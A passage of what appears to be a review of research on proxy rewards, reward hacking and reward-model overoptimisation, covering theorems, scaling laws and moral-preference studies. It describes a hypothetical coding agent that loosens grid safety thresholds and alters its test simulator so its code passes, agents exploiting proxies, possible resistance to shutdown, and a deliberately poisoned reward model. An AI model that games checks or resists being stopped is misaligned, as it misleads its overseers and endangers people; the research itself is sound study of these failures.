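Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer would have to provide in advance to make later changes unnecessary. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen safety threshold, which lies between the value of the status quo and what a highly capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. They prove a lower bound on the information needed to avoid catastrophe in a simplified world where the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and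 even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome. A safe proxy would then need at least 2.3 billion bits of information about people's values, while a million comparisons provide at most a million bits.

Real values have patterns, so a learner can infer some from others and may need far fewer bits of information. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would still not make a fixed proxy adequate, but they analyse only a special case and leave the rest for later work. They suggest updating the proxy continually instead. The designer could comment on the agent's behaviour as it acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

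### Stopping when things get worse

The least demanding remedy is to run the system until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. People only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling; they don't have to measure it. In the example with happiness and beauty, a system that began with both at 3 and used its spare resources first would raise true utility to 6.58 before it began to fall. Stopping there would capture nearly all the possible gain.

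Marklund and colleagues prove a related result called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy that carries very little information about people's values can improve on the status quo, if the optimisation pressure is low enough. The result guarantees that some suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but does not identify them. Some proposed designs limit the pressure, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions. Such a limit also gives up some of the good that a more capable system might have done.

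Neth finds stopping plausible for public policy and for AI, but it has difficulties. An AI system might resist being switched off, though he thinks that problem is easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world. It can also be hard to tell why things are getting worse. A natural disaster could make a useful system look harmful, and good luck could hide the damage done by a harmful one.

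The harm may also go unnoticed until it is too late to stop. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The operators would see fewer outages and good test results until a catastrophic blackout.

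## Can a target be almost right and still dangerous?

A proxy that is never more than slightly wrong about any outcome is fairly safe. Suppose true utility runs from 0 to 1, and the proxy scores every outcome within 0.01 of its true utility. At worst, the proxy overrates the outcome it ranks highest by 0.01 and underrates the best outcome by 0.01, so choosing by the proxy loses at most 0.02 of true utility.

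To rely on this, someone would have to check every outcome. Developers instead measure a reward model's average error on a sample, which can be small even when the model badly misjudges a rare outcome, as in the earlier example of harm. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies. The answer's true utility is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The model scores all other answers correctly, and the best of them is worth 0.99. Its average error is 0.0001, yet an assistant that maximises the score will give the harmful answer every time, with a regret of 0.99.

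Optimisation makes the harmful answer 10,000 times as common as it was in the data, which turns an average error of 0.0001 into one of 1. Theorists describe this with a coverage coefficient, which is large when a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) relies on behaviour that is rare in the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves limits on regret that combine the learner's error with coverage. If the learner only maximises its estimated score, the data must cover every policy that might score highest. If it also subtracts a penalty for relying on poorly covered behaviour, the data need only cover the best policy well. But setting the penalty requires knowing the size of the learner's error and the coverage of each policy.

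### Proxies that never reverse a preference

One could ignore the size of the errors and ask only whether the proxy ever ranks two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and true utility hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

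Here $J$ is a policy's expected total score. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower true utility. A simplification, in this formal sense, is an unhackable proxy that keeps existing ties, turns at least one strict preference into a tie, and reverses none.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, while the proxy gives one point for each. The proxy is a simplification because any two of the rooms are worth more than the third. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is no longer a simplification, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, although the two together are worth only 2.5.

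The first proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten. It cleans 1.1 rooms a day on average, so the proxy ranks this policy above cleaning only the kitchen. But the owner values this policy at 1.15 a day and a clean kitchen at 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as true utility does or give them all the same score. This is because a policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. On a plot of these frequencies, policies with equal scores lie on parallel lines or planes. Unless the proxy's lines run in the same direction as those of true utility, the two sets cross, and near a crossing a change in policy can always raise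 the proxy score while lowering true utility. The result still holds if the system considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with almost no randomness.

For a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from true utility and doesn't score every policy the same, unless the policies all lie on a single line. A designer might therefore gain some safety by letting a system choose only from a short list of policies. The single-line exception comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects the original theorem.

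Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of hackability is very strict. A single small reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it is between policies that no system would ever adopt. For example, a dishwashing proxy gives a low score to a robot that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but no robot is likely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect guarantee for narrow targets but doesn't show that they usually do harm.

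### Measuring the distance between two targets

The difference between a proxy's scores and true utility is a poor measure of how much harm the proxy could do. If two actions are worth 0.001 and −0.001, a proxy that swaps these scores is off by only 0.002 on each, but it ranks them backwards. Doubling every score can change the numbers much more without changing the ranking.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid this. They first remove differences that cannot affect how the two functions rank policies, then rescale both functions to a standard size and measure the gap that remains. If the proxy ranks policy $\pi'$ at least as high as $\pi$, the true utility lost by switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ has an upper limit:

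$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \le U\,(J_{\max} - J_{\min})\,d$$

$J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest true utility that any policy achieves, $d$ is the STARC distance, and $U$ is a constant for the environment. The loss from the worst such switch also has a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant. Worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

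For the cleaning robot, one version of the distance is half the gap between the two lists of room values after rescaling each list to length 1. The last column gives the worst loss from such a switch, as a share of the range between cleaning nothing and cleaning everything:

| True values of the rooms | Proxy values | Distance | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.13 | 22% |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.22 | 36% |
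| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.46 | 67% |

The third proxy is further from true utility than the second but has a slightly smaller worst loss. This can happen because the distance only sets an upper limit on the loss.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was about 0.86 for a standard STARC measure and 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. Calculating the distance requires knowing the true reward function. Researchers can therefore use it to grade a learning method in a test environment where they know that function, but a designer can't use it to check whether a system has learned what people want.

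### One wrong score in four

Cross and colleagues study proxies that pass a strict test before deployment and still fail afterwards. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it hard enough, by any route, leads to the worst possible outcome for people. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and training guarantees that the proxy's score is wrong for at most a given share of them.

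In one example, an agent sets two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight on. Sending one train round a turn causes a delay, and sending both causes a crash.

| Setting | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy scores three of the four settings exactly right, but an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. If people give no state a perfect score of 1, one wrong score can always be catastrophic. If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also score all of those wrongly, so in a world with two perfect states, it takes at least three errors to make a proxy catastrophic.

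The test quickly becomes impractical as the world grows. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so training would have to guarantee an error rate below 0.1 per cent to rule out even one wrong score. For thirty switches, the rate would have to be below one in a billion.

Suppose the world varies continuously and training guarantees that the proxy is rarely off by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that the proxy can still be catastrophic, however small the tolerance and however rare the larger errors. They construct such a proxy by taking true utility and adding a spike that raises the worst state's score to 1 but is narrow enough to satisfy the guarantee. If the spike covers a millionth of the distribution used for testing, a million random checks will miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

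The proof allows the spike to be as steep as necessary. If the proxy could change only gradually, the spike would have to be wider and easier to find, but this helps less in a world with many dimensions. A spike a fifth as wide as the world in every direction covers a fifth of a one-dimensional world and about a ten-millionth of a ten-dimensional one.

### Every feature, wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also consider tradeoff proxies, which have the right features but the wrong weights. Maximising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls, but it may lead to the wrong part of that frontier. They prove that maximising some tradeoff proxy will lower true utility to a given level or below exactly when the frontier contains a state that bad. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction,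 but weights them wrongly, could therefore give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

How wrong the weights must be depends on the shape of the frontier. In the earlier example with happiness and beauty, true utility is their sum and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Suppose the proxy gives happiness more weight than beauty:

| Weight on happiness (beauty = 1) | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
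|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness reduces true utility by less than 3 per cent, and the error must be nineteenfold to eliminate beauty. This supports Grace's doubt that valuing satisfaction a little too highly relative to joy would be a disaster.

The frontier curves here because each further unit of happiness takes more resources than the last. If happiness and beauty instead had to add up to 10, the frontier would be a straight line. Suppose true utility is happiness multiplied by beauty, so the best split is 5 and 5, for a true utility of 25. Maximising a proxy that adds the two but gives happiness 1 per cent more weight would produce 10 units of happiness and no beauty, so true utility would be zero. Rough weights are therefore much safer when the features have diminishing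 returns.

### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues concede that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe their spike as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they would have to assume which proxies training tends to produce. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the choice of programming language, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann. Choosing a different language could therefore make the calculated probability of a given proxy as high or as low as one likes.

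Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that limits on data, model size and computing power guarantee some gap between what developers intend and what a trained system does, even if the developers specify their objective perfectly. Nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would make that gap seriously harmful, so they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

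Their claim that there will always be a gap is hard to dispute. They also suggest that severe failure is plausibly the default, because the gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. This is less convincing, since a proxy can turn out well without meeting the conditions of any known guarantee. A small error that ordinary training tends to produce and that does great harm would be a stronger reason for worry.

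### Mistaking means for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes such an error. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes her means for her end will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

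In their example, even a slight version of this mistake leads to the worst possible result. An agent starts in a waiting area, where each attempt to leave has a small chance of success, say one in 100. If it succeeds, it moves to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point, and then to a goal, where it gains, say, 100. It then returns to the waiting area. An agent that keeps repeating this loop gains about 0.97 points per step on average.

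Now suppose the proxy scores the stepping stone at 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. The agent can go round as before, which now scores 0.99 per step, or stay on the stepping stone, which scores 1 per step. It stays, so its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can get. The proxy is off by 2 in one place, on a scale from −1 to 100, but this error matters a lot because the agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely and can only rarely revisit the goal.

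Standard reward learning makes this kind of error because it assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour only by what happens in it, when they also judge it partly by where it seems to be heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, a learner with unlimited data will score each situation by its long-run prospects instead of its immediate reward, so more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error. In their three-part example, the error leads to the worst result whenever the goal is worth more than a modest amount.

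Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. A therapist credited for each short success could repeat the first exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and earn it no more credit.

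In 1999, Ng and colleagues published a safe way to reward progress. The designer sets the bonuses so that the agent loses the credit if it goes back, and gains nothing by going in circles or staying put. But the designer must know which rewards are for progress, and the learner failed to work that out from people's choices.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight errors covers only their small example. They think their definition, which requires the proxy to be an exact blend of immediate reward and long-run value, is probably too restrictive for real systems. But they answer part of the objection about likelihood, because the error they study comes from the way people normally make choices.

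### Staying close to known behaviour

The agent on the ladder spends all its time somewhere human players pass through in a moment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest preventing such failures by keeping a system close to behaviour for which the proxy is known to work. They require only that the proxy correlate with true reward in the situations reached by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In one of their simulations, some self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars that maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so the traffic already on it flows freely while everyone else waits indefinitely.

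They prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves true reward:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The correlation is $r$, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is 0 if they behave identically and infinite if the new policy does anything the base policy never does.

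Suppose the base policy's proxy scores follow a bell curve, and the new policy repeats only the best-scoring part of what the base policy did. The limit then gives these guarantees:

| Part repeated | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, $r = 0.8$ | Guaranteed true gain, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Best tenth | 9 | 1.75 | none | 0.50 |
| Best hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | none | none |

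A better proxy can withstand more optimisation, but even a correlation of 0.9 guarantees no gain if the system is very selective. These are worst-case figures, and the actual gain may be much larger.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by subtracting a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table shows the true reward in three simulations. Higher is better, and the first two rows are in thousands.

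| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty gave far worse results than the base policy in the traffic, glucose control and pandemic simulations. With the best penalty, it achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about a fifth in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. These results use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a designer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose it this way.

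The kind of penalty matters too. Developers of chat assistants usually penalise changes in the system's actions. For glucose control, this worked slightly worse than keeping the base policy. Giving a little less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over time it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the system reached worked better.

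Keeping a system close to its original behaviour doesn't help if the proxy is badly wrong about common outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies that each overrate some output by as much as 0.9. The first gives its high scores to rare, poor outputs, and the second makes its largest error on a common one. The average true reward starts at 0.31. As a system selects more strongly for the first proxy, true reward rises to about 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. With the second proxy, it falls from the start.

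### How large the errors can get

Developers usually restrain a chat assistant with a penalty on KL divergence, another measure of how far its behaviour departs from the original model's. KL divergence penalises large departures less than $\chi^2$ does. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that whether the KL penalty works can depend on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. They write the proxy as the sum of true utility $V$ and an error $X$. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a high value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value rises, and light-tailed otherwise.

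If the proxy score's error is heavy-tailed, a system can score extremely well while barely departing from the original model. For example, an assistant that earns a score of a billion on one reply in a million raises its average score by 1,000, even if its other replies don't change. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score, almost no KL divergence from the original model, and no more true utility than it has.

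If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit, provided that true utility has no upper limit. For example, suppose true utility and the error both follow the same bell curve with a mean of 0. An outcome that scores 10 then has an average true utility of 5, so selecting for high scores also selects for good outcomes. Suppose instead that the error exceeds any value $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$, while true utility follows a standard bell curve. An error above 10 is then more than a hundred billion billion times as likely as a true utility above 10. Almost every outcome with a very high score has that score because of a large error, and its true utility is about average.

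Kwa and colleagues show why the independence condition matters with an example in which the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad outcomes but makes light-tailed errors about middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of true utility, but the highest scores nearly always go to middling outcomes, because a large error is much more common than an extremely good outcome. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that without independence, optimising a proxy with light-tailed errors can even be harmful, and that lighter tails can make this worse.

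Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of text sequences, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors, though one set of results was ambiguous. They could not rule out rare extreme scores, because there were more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences to search. They also think real errors are probably not independent of true utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

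## What do learned models of preference miss in practice?

Proofs can show that a small error could do great harm, but finding out which errors trained models make requires experiments. One of the largest sources of evidence is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. It collected about forty million decisions from people in more than 200 countries.

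Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared simple models of people's choices with a neural network, using the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each simple model scores both groups and predicts choices from the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. One adds up a fixed value for each character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. Another applies one penalty if saving the group means swerving and a second if the group is crossing illegally. The hybrid model combines these two approaches and has 22 parameters, while the network receives the same information and has more than 3,000.

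| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules | 63.0% |
| Values of characters | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of both | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six extra rules | 76.0% |
| Hybrid after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The hybrid scored only 1.2 percentage points lower than the network, and it did better on small samples, as expected from the statistical case for simple targets. The last row comes from looking up the majority's choice in the same data. About a fifth of the judgements went against the majority, and no model that ignores who is answering could predict those.

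### A basic rule worth less than half a point

Agrawal and colleagues looked for what the hybrid was missing by finding the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. Comparing its predictions with the raw choices would have worked less well, because the biggest differences are then often flukes. For example, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants in one dilemma apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, while between 11 and 26 per cent made that choice in 44 very similar dilemmas.

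The hybrid and the network differed most in dilemmas where a person was crossing illegally in the car's path and the car could save them only by swerving into an animal that was crossing legally. The hybrid's weighted sum included two minor penalties, one for swerving and one for crossing illegally, which together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. In one of these dilemmas, it predicted that 64 per cent of participants would let the person die, but only about 20 per cent did. Most people seemed to follow a rule that humans come before animals whatever the traffic signal shows.

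Adding that rule and five others, including one for young versus old, raised accuracy from 75.6 to 76.0 per cent. A developer who judged models by accuracy alone could easily decide that the extra rules were not worth adding.

Later rounds revealed subtler considerations. Participants were more lenient towards children who crossed illegally, as long as no adult was with them. Agrawal and colleagues relate this to the legal idea that children often do not know they are doing wrong. But some of the missing detail looks more like prejudice. In a follow-up experiment, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 per cent lower than they saved other people. When no signal showed who was crossing legally, they also gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt than men and large people.

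Leaving out the rule about humans and animals would be a serious omission, but leaving out the treatment of criminals and large people might not be. If participants would reject those patterns after full consideration, the patterns aren't part of true utility, and a simplification that drops them is an improvement.

Standard tests of reward models can be just as insensitive to moral losses. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took an open reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and trained it further on 1,000 pairs that marked harmful medical advice as better than sound advice. The original model had scored sound advice higher in all of 799 test pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home repairs. The retrained model scored harmful advice higher in 88 per cent of them. Yet its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, fell only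 from 83.8 to 78.5, still above the 77.9 of another leading reward model that had not been tampered with.

The reversal was deliberate sabotage, so it is not evidence that ordinary simplification reverses preferences about harm. But a designer who checked only a simplified model's overall score could miss even a reversal this large.

### Reasons that don't fit a weighted sum

The Moral Machine recorded people's choices but not their reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney and why. Each participant compared three pairs of patients, who differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependents and time on the waiting list. Several research teams have proposed learning people's moral preferences for this decision, usually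 assuming that a person scores each patient by a weighted sum of such features and chooses the one with the higher score.

Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. One treated having dependents as yes-or-no, reasoning that even one child who loses a parent suffers enormously. Suppose this person must choose between a patient with four dependents who would gain 10 years of life and a patient with one dependent who would gain 14. Both have dependents, so this person would choose the second patient, who gains more years. A weighted sum that counts each dependent as two years gives the first patient 18 and the second 16, so it picks the first. Lowering the weight on dependents would fix this case but could give the wrong answer when only one patient has dependents.

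For other participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. Some counted dependents only if they were young, and some were reluctant to count obesity against a patient if it came from genes or poverty. Several considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

The same feature could also matter for different reasons. Some participants considered a history of smoking or drinking because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others held patients responsible for what they had already done. Both groups might give past smoking the same weight in the training examples, but they would disagree about a patient who quit years ago. A model that learns only the weight can't determine which judgment a participant would make about that patient, because it doesn't capture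 the reason.

These losses matter because they could affect who gets a kidney. How often they would change a decision is unknown, because Keswani and colleagues had only 20 participants and did not fit models to their choices. Many participants said that assigning weights came closest to how they decided, although they could not give exact numbers. The Moral Machine results suggest that a weighted sum could be right in most cases and still fail in a few that people feel strongly about.

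Some of the complexity may also be a way of coping with a hard choice. Participants often ignored small differences or fell back on a single feature when they were stuck. One participant chose a patient with a dependent because ten more years could see a child through to adulthood, but added that they would not sleep well after the decision. Participants might not want a system to copy these shortcuts exactly.

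Four of the 20 participants also changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports similar instability in choices about kidneys. Models trained on different sessions with the same participants made significantly different predictions. So part of what a simple model fails to reproduce may be noise. But two of the interview participants changed their minds about dependents after being asked for their reasons. Their later answers may be closer to what they would think on full consideration. If so, a model that fitted their first answers perfectly would have learned the wrong preferences.

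### What bigger models and more data recover

If a reward model misses things because it is too small or has seen too few comparisons, a developer can enlarge it or collect more comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to carefully measure how much this helps. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. Its scores, which they called gold scores, stood in for true utility. They trained proxy reward models of three million to three billion parameters on its choices, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

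The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. When the system generated $n$ answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$\text{gold score} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, so it measures optimisation pressure. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and returns to its starting value when $d$ reaches 5. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the value of $d$ at which it occurs.

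Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data improved all of them, and larger ones usually improved faster. A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance from the original model.

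Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits one of these curves to methods that train an assistant on preferences without a separate reward model. It also finds that small models rely more heavily on simple features such as an answer's length, which hints at what they keep. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining a reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

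Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain in gold score} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The rule comes from a model in which optimising a reward is like picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best draw improves as the number of draws grows, but more and more slowly. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

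If the rule holds at larger scales, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent, and doubling the gain achievable with a thousand would take a trillion. The rule also implies that the allowed divergence, which limits how hard a developer can optimise, should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A tighter limit gives up some of the possible gain, while a looser one risks overoptimisation.

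These experiments measure how much a proxy loses but don't identify what it loses. The gold model is a learned network, so if it ignores some moral consideration, the experiments can't detect that a proxy ignores it too. The gold score is also an average, so a rare disaster may barely change it.

### Compressing a reward model on purpose

Another response to overoptimisation is to give the reward model less information. As *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out, people usually prefer more detailed answers, which are also longer, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to filter out such features with an information bottleneck, a narrow internal summary through which everything the model uses must pass. Training looks for the summary that maximises

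$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

$X$ is the pair of answers, $S$ is the summary and $Y$ records which answer people chose. The left term is the information the summary carries about people's choices, and the right term is any other information it carries about the answers. A larger $\beta$ means more compression here but less in Arumugam and Van Roy's formula.

In practice, the network describes each answer with a list of numbers and adds noise to them. Each number is a random draw from a bell curve, whose mean $m$ and variance $v$ depend on the answer. Training charges for any departure from a standard bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

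$$\text{charge} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + v - 1 - \ln v\right)$$

A number that follows the standard normal distribution for every answer incurs no information penalty, but it carries no information about any of them. Suppose the network uses one number to record whether an answer is clear, with a mean of 2 for clear answers, −2 for unclear ones and a variance of 0.1. The information penalty is then 2.7 for each answer and 5.4 for a pair. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, recording clarity must therefore reduce the average prediction penalty by at least 0.27. If it raises the model's accuracy from 50 per cent to a well-calibrated 88 per cent, it reduces that penalty by about 0.33 and is worth recording. If other features already give 80 per cent accuracy, the rise to 88 reduces the penalty by only 0.13, so clarity isn't worth recording this way, although a weaker signal of it might be.

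Miao and colleagues tested the method with a seven-billion-parameter gold model and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons in some runs. When they optimised an assistant against an ordinary reward model, its gold score eventually fell. With the bottleneck, the score kept rising, whether or not some labels were wrong. Overoptimised answers were also outliers in the summary, so outliers could serve as a warning when no gold score is available.

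The method treats information as relevant if it predicts the recorded choices, so it can preserve raters' errors. If raters reliably favour long answers for their length alone, length predicts their choices and can pass through the bottleneck. If they overlook a dangerous dose in medical advice, information about the dose doesn't help predict their choices, so training encourages the bottleneck to remove it.

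In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla examined what compression removed from such reward models. They applied sparse autoencoders just before and just after the bottleneck to break the network's internal activity into separate features, which people can often interpret. The features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, while features relevant to safety survived but became weaker. On RewardBench, the best compressed model had a lower average score than ordinary reward models. Liu and Shukla describe the result as a specialised safety auditor that is worse at judging preferences in general.

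Here the morally important part was not the first to be lost. But these models learned from preference data about safety, where safety features are most likely to be preserved. The same is true of Luo and colleagues' similar finding. Neither result covers data in which harm rarely varies, where reverse water-filling predicts the heaviest loss.

Liu and Shukla's lower scores don't necessarily contradict Miao and colleagues' improvement, because the two teams measured different things. RewardBench tests how well a reward model judges a fixed set of answers, whereas the gold score shows what happens when an assistant is searching for answers that the reward model overrates. A compressed model could therefore judge fixed answers less accurately but be safer against that kind of search.

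Reward models can also lose distinctions when nobody sets out to compress them. As a control for their experiment with harmful advice, Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers that were all sound, marking the more polite answer in each pair as better. Learning this harmless preference blurred the difference between sound and harmful advice:

| | Before | After politeness training |
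|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which harmful advice scored higher | 0% | 9.5% |
| The same, medical advice only | 0% | 22% |
| Average lead of sound advice | 37.1 | 3.0 |
| Spread of the leads (standard deviation) | 13.3 | 2.3 |

Part of the fall from 37.1 to 3.0 happened because training shrank all the scores. In standard deviations, the lead fell by about half, from 2.8 to 1.3. The angle between the network's internal representations of sound and harmful advice shrank from about 28 degrees to 4.

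The damage was uneven. On another 800 pairs, written for open-ended questions such as what to do when bored, the retrained model still scored the sound answer higher 99.9 per cent of the time. But in medicine, where it had learned to reward politeness, it now scored harmful advice higher in more than a fifth of the pairs.

### Following the style instead of the value

In everyday choices, a value and a surface trait often go together, which makes them harder to separate than politeness and soundness are in a laboratory. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that inferred a preference for family medicine would recommend family doctors, including brusque ones, and pass over a specialist who explains things well.

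Their test creates such coincidences on purpose. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user whose preferred value always comes paired with the same style. For instance, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but writes informally or one that is fair but writes formally.

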